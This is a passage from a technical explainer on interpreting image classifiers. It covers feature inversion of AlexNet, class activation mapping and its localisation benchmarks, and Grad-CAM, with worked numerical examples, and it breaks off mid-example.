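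### What the search recovered from AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet validation images. They did this with three strengths of the total variation term, each ten times the one before. They measured error as the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. At 100%, the reconstruction would match the original no better than an unrelated photograph would.

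In the table, fc6, fc7 and fc8 are the fully connected layers of AlexNet's head, and the 1,000 numbers in fc8 are the class scores.

| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Error, weak prior | Error, medium prior | Error, strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
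| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

They chose the strength for each layer partly by eye, using the weak prior for the earliest layers, the medium one up to conv4 and the strong one from conv5 onwards. With these settings, the error was above 20% at only four of the network's 20 processing steps, counting ReLU, pooling and normalisation separately. At the last step it was 8.5%. The same method had an error of 28% on HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions that predates deep learning, so AlexNet was no harder to invert than HOG despite its depth.

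The reconstructions from the convolutional layers are close to photographs but get fuzzier with depth. A face appears as a blot in a raw conv5 map, but the 256 maps together contain enough information to reconstruct much of the image. From fc6 onwards, the search produces parts similar to those in the photograph but arranged differently. Some of these parts are still recognisable in reconstructions from fc8. The method also recovered distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet category.

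The low error at fc8 therefore does not mean that the two images look alike. The error measures only how closely their 1,000 fc8 values match. An input image for AlexNet has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, and a search that can vary all of them has a great deal of freedom to match those 1,000.

Weakening the prior lowered the fc8 error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the resulting images barely resembled anything natural. Some unrecognisable images therefore have almost the same features as a photograph, and only the prior's penalty keeps the search from producing them.

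### Several reconstructions of one photograph

Starting the search from different noise gives different reconstructions. With the two-pixel layer, only the larger pixel affects the output, so if the search has no prior and starts at (1, 0.5), gradient descent raises only x₁ and ends at (5, 0.5). From (0.5, 1) it ends at (0.5, 5). The difference between the two reconstructions shows what the layer has discarded, in this case the position of the bright pixel.

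Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same comparison on real layers. Reconstructions of a flamingo from fc7 and fc8 showed several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) extended the comparison to VGG-16. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a layer in the last convolutional block differed slightly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions of an abstract painting had much the same texture, but their corners, edges and patches of colour were in different places. When reconstructed from fc7, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph.

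Such differences could also mean that the search had got stuck on a poor answer. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet from 24 starting points for each of 24 photographs. The errors for one photograph generally had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the reconstructions matched the target about equally well. The exception was the strongest prior, which they recommend for the deepest layers. In a second check, which included those layers, AlexNet assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions made with a suitable prior to the original photograph's class in most cases. Some of these reconstructions look very odd to a person.

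They also tested whether the prior helps people. Thirteen participants unfamiliar with this line of research saw pairs of reconstructions and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. At all four layers tested, participants preferred reconstructions made with a prior over those made without one, and for very deep layers they preferred a strong prior. This preference is a good reason to use a prior in a visualisation, but it does not make the reconstruction more accurate.

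Inversion can also be restricted to part of a layer by leaving the other activations out of the feature distance. The prior then flattens any region of the image that does not affect the remaining activations. Reconstructions made this way from a central 5 × 5 block of positions showed that map positions often depend on less than their full receptive field. Mahendran and Vedaldi also applied the method to channels in AlexNet, whose early layers consist of two groups that do not exchange information until the third convolution. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mostly fine detail in brightness. Nobody had designed this difference, and it would be hard to see by looking at hundreds of maps separately.

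### Training a decoder to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder, a second network that maps features to an image. They kept AlexNet fixed and trained a separate decoder for each of its layers.

The decoder for fc8 passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. Five "up-convolutional" layers then enlarge the grid to 128 × 128. Each layer doubles the width and height by replacing each value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, then runs 5 × 5 filters over the result. The last layer outputs three channels, for red, green and blue.

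Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the decoders on the ImageNet training photographs. If xᵢ is a photograph, φᵢ its features and f the decoder, training reduces the total squared pixel error:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(φᵢ)‖²

When several photographs share the same features, the decoder has to give one answer for all of them. The answer with the lowest squared error is their mean, so an ideal decoder computes

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

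This is the average of all natural images with the features φ₀, weighted by how common each one is. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image.

Suppose that the training set for the two-pixel layer contains equal numbers of (5, 0) and (0, 5). Both have the feature 5. If the decoder answers (a, b), its average squared error is

½[(5 − a)² + b²] + ½[a² + (5 − b)²]

This is 25 if the decoder returns (5, 0), (0, 5) or (5, 5), and it reaches its minimum of 12.5 at (2.5, 2.5). The decoder therefore returns (2.5, 2.5), whose feature is 2.5, so an average of pre-images need not be a pre-image.

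Averaging is useful, though, because the reconstruction blurs only where the possible photographs differ, which gives a rough idea of what the layer has lost. The decoder is also fast, taking about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. It needs no gradients from the network under study, so it also works on features that have no gradients.

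However, the decoder learns a prior from its training photographs, and this prior can supply content that the features lack. If every training pair in the example had been (5, 0), the decoder would return (5, 0) and appear to have recovered the position of the bright pixel. Dosovitskiy and Brox observed the same effect with HOG features computed from greyscale images, which contain no colour. Their decoder often gave sky, sea, grass and trees the correct colours anyway. It left some areas grey, such as people in one photograph, and occasionally coloured others wrongly. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) states more generally that a decoder's output depends on its architecture and training data as well as on the features.

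### Colour and position in the last layer

The reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look much like the photographs, but with less fine detail at each layer. Quality drops clearly from conv5 to fc6. The blurred images from fc7 and fc8 still have the right colours and show large objects in roughly the right place. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the top layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect of a classifier, which does not need to preserve either.

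They measured the pixel error of their reconstructions as a share of the average distance between two test images. They reported that this error roughly doubles from conv5 to fc6. A year later, they reported a smaller rise for the same method, from 35% to 51%, followed by 56% at fc7 and 58% at fc8.

A layer might give a poor reconstruction because it has too few numbers to describe an image, or because training for classification removed information. To separate the two causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet and the decoder together as an autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its input. With layers of the same sizes, reconstruction errors from the higher layers were much lower, and reconstructions from conv5 were almost perfect. Much of the loss therefore comes from what AlexNet learned for classification rather than from the size of its layers.

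An experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggests that the colours in the fc8 reconstructions come from the features rather than from guesses by the decoder. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version, then decoded the fc8 features of all three. The reconstructions reproduced the colours precisely. Since the decoder and its prior were the same each time, the differences between the reconstructions must have come from the features. A decoder trained on photographs would also be unlikely to guess that an apple is blue.

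They then tested which of the 1,000 class scores carried the colour information. In one test they kept only the five largest scores and set the rest to zero, and in another they set only the five largest to zero. The reconstruction depended little on the top five and mainly on the many classes with low probabilities. A plausible explanation is that the top classes identify the object and their scores change little with its appearance, while the scores of hundreds of unlikely classes can each shift slightly with colour, background or layout.

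*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) applies a similar test to more recent image encoders. It applies a linear transformation to the features, for example one intended to add colour to a greyscale picture, and checks whether the decoded image changes accordingly. The decoder was not trained on this transformation.

### The on/off code in fc6 and fc7

Dosovitskiy and Brox also damaged the features in controlled ways before decoding them. If a change to the features leaves the reconstruction intact, whatever it destroyed was not important for recovering the image. They used two kinds of damage:

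- **Binarisation** keeps the sign of each value and sets all magnitudes to the same number. After a ReLU there are no negative values, so this records only which units are on and which are off.
- **Dropout** sets a random half of the values to zero.

In both cases they rescaled the features to keep their overall length the same.

Binarisation hardly changed the reconstructions from fc7, and changed those from fc6 even less. In fc6, nearly all the recoverable information about the image lies in which units are active. This pattern of 4,096 entries fits into 512 bytes, while the input image takes about 155,000. From the pattern and its own prior, the decoder can produce a blurred picture with the right colours and layout.

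Dropout degraded reconstructions more than binarisation did, even in the layers where AlexNet's training had used dropout. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined the two, dropping a random half of the activations made reconstructions from fc6 and fc7 substantially worse, but dropping the weakest half of the active ones had only a small effect. They suggest that the exact value of a unit in these layers carries little information about the image but may indicate how important the unit is.

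Classification is similarly insensitive to the exact values. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's features to recognise 20 kinds of object and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Reducing the features to ones and zeros lowered the score from 71.7 to 71.5 for fc6 and from 74.1 to 73.7 for fc7. The loss was larger in the convolutional layers, from 65.6 to 60.8 in conv5 and from 25.1 to 17.7 in conv1. Only about 16% of the 4,096 units in fc6, or roughly 660, were active for a given image.

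Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the on/off code to training for classification with dropout, because reconstructions from autoencoders with the same layers were very sensitive to any damage to their features. *Readout Representation* (2025) tested another kind of damage by adding increasing amounts of disturbance to the features of VGG-19 and then searching for matching images. Reconstructions from the early and middle convolutional layers stayed faithful even when the disturbance was substantial.

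Blending the features of two photographs also gives different results at conv5 and fc6. Decoding blended conv5 features produces one photograph laid over the other, much like a blend of their pixels. With fc6 features, one image gradually morphs into the other.

### Why the two methods disagree

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the top layers lose colour and position, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovers both from the same layers of nearly the same network. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of inverse. Mahendran and Vedaldi search for an image whose features match the target, φ(x) ≈ φ₀, whereas the decoder is trained to return the original photograph, f(φ(x)) ≈ x. The two methods would give the same answer if every photograph had unique features,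 but their results can differ widely when many images share the same features.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the results in pixels and in features. In both cases, 100% is the average distance between two different photographs.

| Layer | Search: feature error | Search: pixel error | Decoder of 2015: pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 19% | 71% | 35% |
| fc6 | 19% | 80% | 51% |
| fc7 | 16% | 82% | 56% |
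| fc8 | 9% | 84% | 58% |

Over the last layers, the search matches the features more and more closely, but the image it produces gets further from the photograph. The table has no feature errors for the 2015 decoder, but Dosovitskiy and Brox reported that a larger decoder, trained on pixel error alone, had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79% at fc6. The AlexNet features of its blurred averages differ from those of the original almost as much as an unrelated photograph's do. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the two-pixel example, where (5, 5) matches the feature and (2.5, 2.5) does not. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly encoded and decoded such a blurred image, it quickly drifted away from the original.

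Neither error measures how good a picture looks. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white zebra stripes. A plain grey square has half the pixel error of the same stripes shifted sideways by one stripe, although the shifted stripes look like the better copy. A decoder trained on pixel error will therefore produce grey whenever the features do not determine exactly where the stripes are. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that such averages are a poor way to study ambiguity, because they merge the alternatives that separate reconstructions would show. They measure error in features because they want to find images that differ from the photograph but have the same features.

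The results on colour are compatible because the two methods optimise different things. Training penalises the decoder for every pixel of the wrong colour, so it learns to use any trace of colour in the features, however faint. The search penalises a wrong colour only if it changes the features. In fc8, the traces of colour appear to be spread over the scores of many unlikely classes, and a search that stops 8.5% short of a perfect match may well miss them. The priors also differ. Total variation favours smooth images of any colour, while training on real photographs biases the decoder towards images like them. AlexNet's last layer therefore does carry information about colour and position, for an input known to be a photograph, but images with other colours and a different arrangement of parts can produce nearly the same class scores.

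Mahendran and Vedaldi later noted that their 2014 alpha-norm term treated red, green and blue separately, which could slightly distort colours, and they replaced it. Some reconstructions from the fully connected layers of VGG-16 still had large green areas. They attributed these to the network, because their revised prior treats all colours equally.

Later decoders, whether adversarial or based on diffusion or flow models, aim for sharp and realistic images instead of averages.

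### Information that a network retains but may not use

Neither method uses the layers after the one it inverts, so a faithful reconstruction is no evidence that the network's decision depends on everything in the reconstruction, such as the green grass behind the dog.

Images can be easier to reconstruct from an untrained network than from a trained one. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) gave VGG-19 random weights and inverted its layers by gradient descent from noise, without any image prior. They recovered a nearly photographic image from every convolutional and pooling layer. With the trained VGG-19, the same procedure rarely recovered even the outlines from the last pooling layer. In their main version, they drew several sets of random weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed one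 reference image, but random weights without this selection also did better than the trained ones. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports that decoders also learn faster and produce better images when the network they invert has random weights.

The layers of a network with random weights retain nearly all of the information in an image, even though the network has not learned to use any of it. Good reconstructions from the convolutional layers of a trained network are therefore partly a consequence of the architecture. If a trained network loses something that a random one keeps, training must have caused the loss, so such losses are more informative than good reconstructions.

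*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same problem for probing classifiers, small models trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. These classifiers may pick up "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. AlexNet classified 19.3% of these images by shape and 32.1% by texture. They then froze the network and trained linear classifiers on its activations. Using activations from the convolutional layers, these classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear classifiers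 had been trained on images of this kind and AlexNet had not. Still, the convolutional layers clearly held a good deal of information about shape that had little influence on the network's classifications. The accuracy for shape fell through the fully connected layers, which suggests that these layers remove much of this information before the class scores are computed.

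## Class activation mapping, 2015 to 2016

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) proposed class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* as a way to find the image regions a classification is based on. CAM uses the weights of the network's head, which feature inversion does not use.

### Splitting a class score over positions

CAM needs a head with global average pooling and a single linear layer. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel k at position (i, j) and N for the number of positions. With wₖ again standing for the weight of channel k for class c, the class score is

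S_c = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + b

Averaging and weighting are both sums, so their order can be swapped:

S_c = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ M_c(i, j) + b, with M_c(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its average plus the bias b equals the class score, so each position contributes M_c(i, j)/N. The bias is not tied to any position, and Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy. They also left out the factor 1/N, which changes the scale of the map but not its pattern. This division of the score among positions is exact, whereas a saliency map relies on an approximation. Producing the map takes one pass through the network, followed by enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph.

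Here is an example with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid. The weights for "dog" are 1 and 0.5, and those for "cat" are −0.5 and 2.

```
channel 1    channel 2    dog map    cat map
4  0         0  0         4  0       -2  0
0  0         0  2         0  1        0  4
```

The channels have averages of 1 and 0.5, so the dog score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and the cat score is −0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The averages of the two class maps equal these scores. The top left position supports "dog" and counts against "cat", while the bottom right supports both, but "cat" more strongly.

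Network In Network had already produced similar maps, using one final channel per category. When Lin and colleagues displayed these maps for CIFAR-10 photographs, the strongest values in the correct category's map were roughly where the object was. CAM produces such a map for any class from channels that all the classes share.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the same network as a patch classifier that scores the receptive field of each position separately and averages the results. Training compares only the average with the correct label, so it provides no information about which patches should score highly.

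### Many channels in one map

Deep layers are hard to read partly because they can spread one feature across many channels, and the weighted sum solves this problem. Suppose fifty channels together encode a dog's face, each responding weakly. No single map would stand out, but if the head has learned to use the pattern, the fifty small products add up to a bright region over the face.

The method works even if individual channels have no meaning. At each position, the class map M_c is the dot product of the class's weights and the channel values. Rotating the channels doesn't change this product if the head undoes the rotation. In a network with CAM's head, the rotation that removed most of Bau and colleagues' concept detectors would therefore leave every class map unchanged.

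The sum also does not show how much each channel contributed. The 4 in the dog map comes from one channel, but a 10 from one channel and a −6 from another would give the same value. Similarly, if channel 1 had the value 4 and channel 2 the value 1 at the same position, the cat map would show −2 + 2 = 0, the same as where neither channel responds. A bright region over a dog also does not show whether the channels behind it encode fur, ear shape or a collar.

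Zhou and colleagues recovered some of this information by ranking the channels by their weight for a class and showing the image patches that activated the top channels most strongly. The top channels for "Lakeland terrier" included detectors for dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room", in a network trained on scenes, included detectors for sofas, tables and fireplaces. The ranking is the same for every photograph because it ignores how strongly each channel responded to that photograph.

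### Boxes from a network trained without boxes

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM mainly on object localisation, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. Their networks had learned only from image labels, which is called weakly supervised localisation. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, they turned the heatmap into a box by keeping the positions above 20% of the map's maximum, taking the largest connected region and drawing the tightest box around it. The top-5 localisation error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses has both the correct class and a box that overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5.

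Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild AlexNet and VGG because both networks have fully connected heads. They replaced the fully connected layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer, then continued training on ImageNet. GoogLeNet already used global average pooling, but its last maps measured only 7 × 7, so the researchers removed its final convolutional layers to get 14 × 14 maps. The table gives top-5 errors on the ImageNet validation images.

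| Network | Classification error, original | Classification error, rebuilt | Localisation error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11.3% | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| VGG | 11.4% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| AlexNet | 19.5% | 26.3% | 52.2% |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | – | 20.9% | 49.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report that rebuilding a network usually lowered its classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The loss was larger for AlexNet until they added two convolutional layers. GoogLeNet's top-1 error rose by 3.1 points, from 31.9% to 35.0%. For localisation, the resolution of the maps mattered more than classification accuracy. The original GoogLeNet classified better than the rebuilt one but localised worse, with an error of 49.3%. Boxes drawn from Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps gave localisation errors of 50.6% on GoogLeNet and 51.5% on VGG.

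On the test images, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9%. This fell to 37.1% when Zhou and colleagues divided their five guesses differently, drawing a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and one loose box for the third. They called this result "surprisingly close" to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained on boxes, but AlexNet is an older network, and a GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%. They had also adopted the five-box rule because it helped on the validation set, which has hand-drawn boxes, so the 37.1% depends partly on box labels.

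A second test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Zhou and colleagues kept the ImageNet-trained network unchanged and fitted a new linear classifier to its averaged maps. Boxes from the resulting heatmaps matched the true box in 41.0% of images, against 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and classifying them again raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Cropping to boxes drawn by people gave 70.5%.

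"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" also tested whether the maps pick out objects that are distinctive of a class rather than just common in its images. The test used 4,675 photographs, covering ten kinds of scene, in which people had outlined the objects. Walls appeared in every bathroom and floors in 85% of them, but the objects that most often overlapped with the bright regions for "bathroom" were sinks, taps and countertops.

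### Average pooling and max pooling

In an earlier localisation method, described in *Is Object Localization for Free?*, Oquab and colleagues (2015) used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each map. They found that their network predicted the approximate positions of objects but not their extents, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the pooling. If one of the zeros in channel 1 rises to 2, the channel's average goes from 1 to 1.5, while its maximum stays at 4. Average pooling therefore rewards a network for responding to every part of an object that helps to identify it, whereas max pooling rewards it only for the most useful part.

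To test this, they trained the rebuilt GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. Top-5 classification errors were similar, at 13.2% for average pooling and 13.9% for max pooling. Localisation errors were 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling. This difference is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because average pooling allows a network to cover the whole object without requiring it. For example, with four positions, a value of 4 at one and 0 at the others gives the same average as a value of 1 at all four.

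### The pull towards distinctive parts

The maps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a bird. *LID 2020* (2020), a report on a competition for learning from imperfect data, gives three causes proposed by the team from Seoul National University: average pooling leads to high weights for channels that respond in small areas, some channels with negative weights respond inside the object, and the threshold for the box depends on the map's maximum.

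The first and third causes reinforce each other. Suppose that, on a 14 × 14 grid, a "head" channel has the value 1 at 4 positions and a "body" channel has the value 1 at 40 other positions. The head channel needs ten times the weight to add as much to the score as the body channel. With weights of 10 and 1, the class map is 10 on the head and 1 on the body. A threshold of 20% of the maximum is 2, so the box encloses the head and excludes the body, although each contributes half of the score.

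Lowering the threshold does not always help. *CREAM* (2022) points out that the less distinctive parts of an object can have values similar to the background's. Choe and colleagues show that in some cases no threshold works. For example, photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a foot. If a perfect patch classifier gives water 0.6 and feet 0.3, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Image labels alone cannot correct this, but adding more photographs of water without ducks would.

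However, a map that highlights the lake may accurately explain the score, because the score may depend on the water. How well a box fits the object is therefore only weak evidence for or against the heatmap's faithfulness.

*Region-CAM* (2025) and *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) still describe incomplete coverage of the object as a weakness of CAM methods. The latter also calls CAM and its variants the most widely used tool for weak localisation.

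### Re-evaluating the localisation results

Between 2017 and 2019, several methods tried to spread the heatmap over the whole object, for example by hiding its most distinctive part during training. Published accuracy for naming a bird and drawing a box around it rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3%. Choe and colleagues doubted that the maps had improved. Many papers had drawn boxes at a fixed threshold, often 20%, which favours methods with flatter maps. Some had also chosen their settings using results on the test images.

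Choe and colleagues therefore compared CAM with five later methods on three network architectures and three datasets. Every method got the same small set of images with boxes or outlines for choosing its settings, 30 random settings to try, and its own best threshold. On average CAM scored 63.8, and the best of the later methods scored 64.0. A longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), used stricter measures, with these results averaged over the three architectures:

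| Dataset | Blob in the centre | CAM | Best of the five later methods | Trained on the labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.9 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 55.9 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| OpenImages | 46.7 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 66.4 |

The ImageNet figures are the percentage of correct boxes, averaged over lenient, medium and strict overlap requirements. The other figures measure how well the map separates the object's pixels from the background. The "blob in the centre" is a bright spot that does not depend on the photograph. The last column gives results for a simple network trained on the 5 to 25 images per class that the other methods used only to choose their settings.

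CAM does well here compared with its successors. It also beat several methods based on pixel gradients on OpenImages, where the best of them averaged 57.5. But its lead over the blob is much smaller than the original comparison with chance suggests. On the birds, at the original IoU threshold of 0.5, CAM scored 68.8% and the blob 59.7%. Photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, so the original chance baseline of 5.5% was very easy to beat.

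These scores still depend on having some boxes. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues evaluated localisation without them. With a ResNet-50, CAM boxed 70.4% of the birds correctly when true boxes guided the choice of model and threshold, but 29.4% when they chose the model by its classification accuracy and set the threshold from the heatmap alone. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.8%. This is partly because localisation peaks early in training and then gets worse while classification continues to improve. Using rough boxes from an existing object-proposal network recovered most of the lost accuracy, giving 68.9% on the birds.

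Murtaza and colleagues also found progress since the 2020 comparison. Three transformer-based methods boxed about 90% of the birds correctly when true boxes guided the choices. On ImageNet the gains were much smaller, and one of the three did worse than CAM.

The question of position comes up again with medical images, because many findings have a usual place in the body. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) made controls by moving each box that CAM produced, for example to the centre of the image, without changing its size. CAM and its gradient-based variant beat the best control for only two to four of seven findings in one collection of X-rays, and for two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat the best control for four to seven findings. A box in a fixed position was right every time for an enlarged heart.

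The boxes in Qiu's study were also too large. With one network, the median CAM box covered 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, so its IoU could not exceed 0.17 even if it was perfectly centred. The maps had only 7 × 7 positions. Whether CAM marks too little or too much thus depends on the grid, the threshold and the size of the target. Qiu found that the threshold and the rule for turning a map into a box each changed the results by more than most published improvements did.

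### What the heatmap assumes

The class score splits exactly across locations only when the network's head consists of average pooling and one linear layer. AlexNet and VGG have to be rebuilt with such a head and retrained, so the heatmap describes the new network, which may use different evidence from the original. Grad-CAM, published soon afterwards, removed the need to rebuild by taking its weights from gradients.

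CAM also assumes that each position in the last convolutional layer represents the pixels at the same location in the image. The class score can be divided exactly among the positions of the 14 × 14 grid, but the value at each position depends on a much larger region of the photograph, and later tests show that the assumption can fail badly.

Class activation mapping also assumes that the score for a class means something on its own. Heatmaps are usually scaled to their own maximum, and *CAPE* (2024) notes that the scaled maps cannot be compared between classes. In the example, the dog and cat maps both peak at 4 and would look equally bright, although the scores are 1.25 and 0.5. Probabilities can be compared between classes, but the probability for the whole image is not the average of the probabilities at each position. Here the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.68, but applying it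 at each of the four positions and averaging gives 0.51.

The softmax also leaves the scores partly undetermined, because adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. Oh and Noh (2025) showed in *Beyond Softmax* that this affects CAM's maps. If every class's weight for channel k increases by δ, every score rises by δ times the channel's average activation and the probabilities stay the same, but every class map gains δ times the channel's activation map.

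In the example, channel 2 has a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". The table shows the effect of adding 1 to both weights or subtracting 1 from both.

| Weights of channel 2 (dog, cat) | Dog map | Scores (dog, cat) | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2 | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] | 1.25, 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 1.5, 3 | [[4, 0], [0, 3]] | 1.75, 1 | 0.68 |
| −0.5, 1 | [[4, 0], [0, −1]] | 0.75, 0 | 0.68 |

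The three networks give the same probabilities for every image, because the shift cancels out regardless of what channel 2 contains. Yet the bottom right position is weak evidence for "dog" in the first, strong evidence for it in the second and evidence against it in the third. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used the same freedom to tamper with a network so that its probabilities were unchanged but its Grad-CAM heatmap tended to be the same whichever class it assigned to the image.

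Ordinary training, however, tends to produce a particular shift. With the usual loss for softmax classifiers, the gradients for one channel's weights add up to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of those weights at its initial value, typically near zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls the average closer to zero. A CAM from such a network therefore shows the evidence for a class relative to the average of all classes. In the example, centring each channel's weights around zero gives the dog map [[3, 0], [0, −1.5]]. The bottom right now counts against "dog", which makes sense if "cat" is the only alternative.

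Oh and Noh addressed the ambiguity by training a second head that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and drawing the heatmap from that head's positive weights. On ImageNet, with the correct class given, this raised CAM's localisation accuracy from 60.8% to 62.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 59.5% to 59.6% for VGG-16. Part of these small gains may come from discarding the negative weights, so the ambiguity seems to do little harm to bounding boxes from normally trained networks. It matters more when someone reads the sign or strength of a single region as evidence for a class. The shift does not affect the difference between two class maps, and *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) builds its contrastive maps from such differences.

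## Grad-CAM and other ways of weighting the maps, 2016 to 2026

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended class heatmaps to networks without CAM's special head. It computes the channel weights from gradients, which are available for any head that allows backpropagation.

Let gₖ(i, j) be the slope of the class score S_c with respect to the value of channel k at position (i, j). Grad-CAM averages these slopes over the N positions of the map and uses the average as the channel's weight:

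αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j)

L_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

A forward pass gives the activation maps and the score, and a backward pass from the score to the chosen layer gives the slopes. The score can be any differentiable output, such as the log probability of a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to a network that answers questions about pictures. When asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the network answered "red". The heatmap for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

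### Grad-CAM on a network with CAM's head

With CAM's head and its weights wₖ, raising any one value of channel k by 1 raises the class score by wₖ/N, so the slope is the same at every position and αₖ = wₖ/N. The Grad-CAM heatmap is therefore

L_c = ReLU(M_c)/N

where M_c is the class activation map. The factor 1/N disappears when software scales the heatmap to its own maximum, which leaves the ReLU as the only difference from CAM.

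In the two-channel example from the previous section, channel 1 has a 4 in the top left corner and channel 2 has a 2 in the bottom right. Their weights are 1 and 0.5 for "dog", and −0.5 and 2 for "cat". Grad-CAM divides these weights by 4.

```
        before ReLU      after ReLU
dog      1     0          1   0
         0     0.25       0   0.25

cat     -0.5   0          0   0
         0     1          0   1
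```

Before the ReLU, the entries of each map add up to the class score, 1.25 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". After it, the cat map adds up to 1, because the ReLU removes the evidence against "cat" in the top left corner.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only regions that support the class, and they expected negative positions to belong to other objects in the photograph. Without the ReLU, the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They reversed the sign of the gradients to map the discarded evidence, the regions that lower the score. For "cat" in the example, this map has 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

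An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how misleading a heatmap can be when it keeps only the supporting evidence. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the map can't show a user why the network rejected "boxer", because it leaves out the evidence against that class.

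### What the average assumes for other heads

A fully connected head has a separate weight for each position, so the slope can vary across a channel. Grad-CAM averages these slopes into one number per channel. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe this averaging as projecting the gradients onto a uniform spatial pattern, which assumes that a channel matters equally everywhere in the map. They consider the assumption reasonable when the object fills the picture but doubtful when it is small, because averaging dilutes the gradient of a small lesion with that of the background.

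Suppose that a layer has one channel and the head multiplies its four values by the slopes below.

```
slopes      activations
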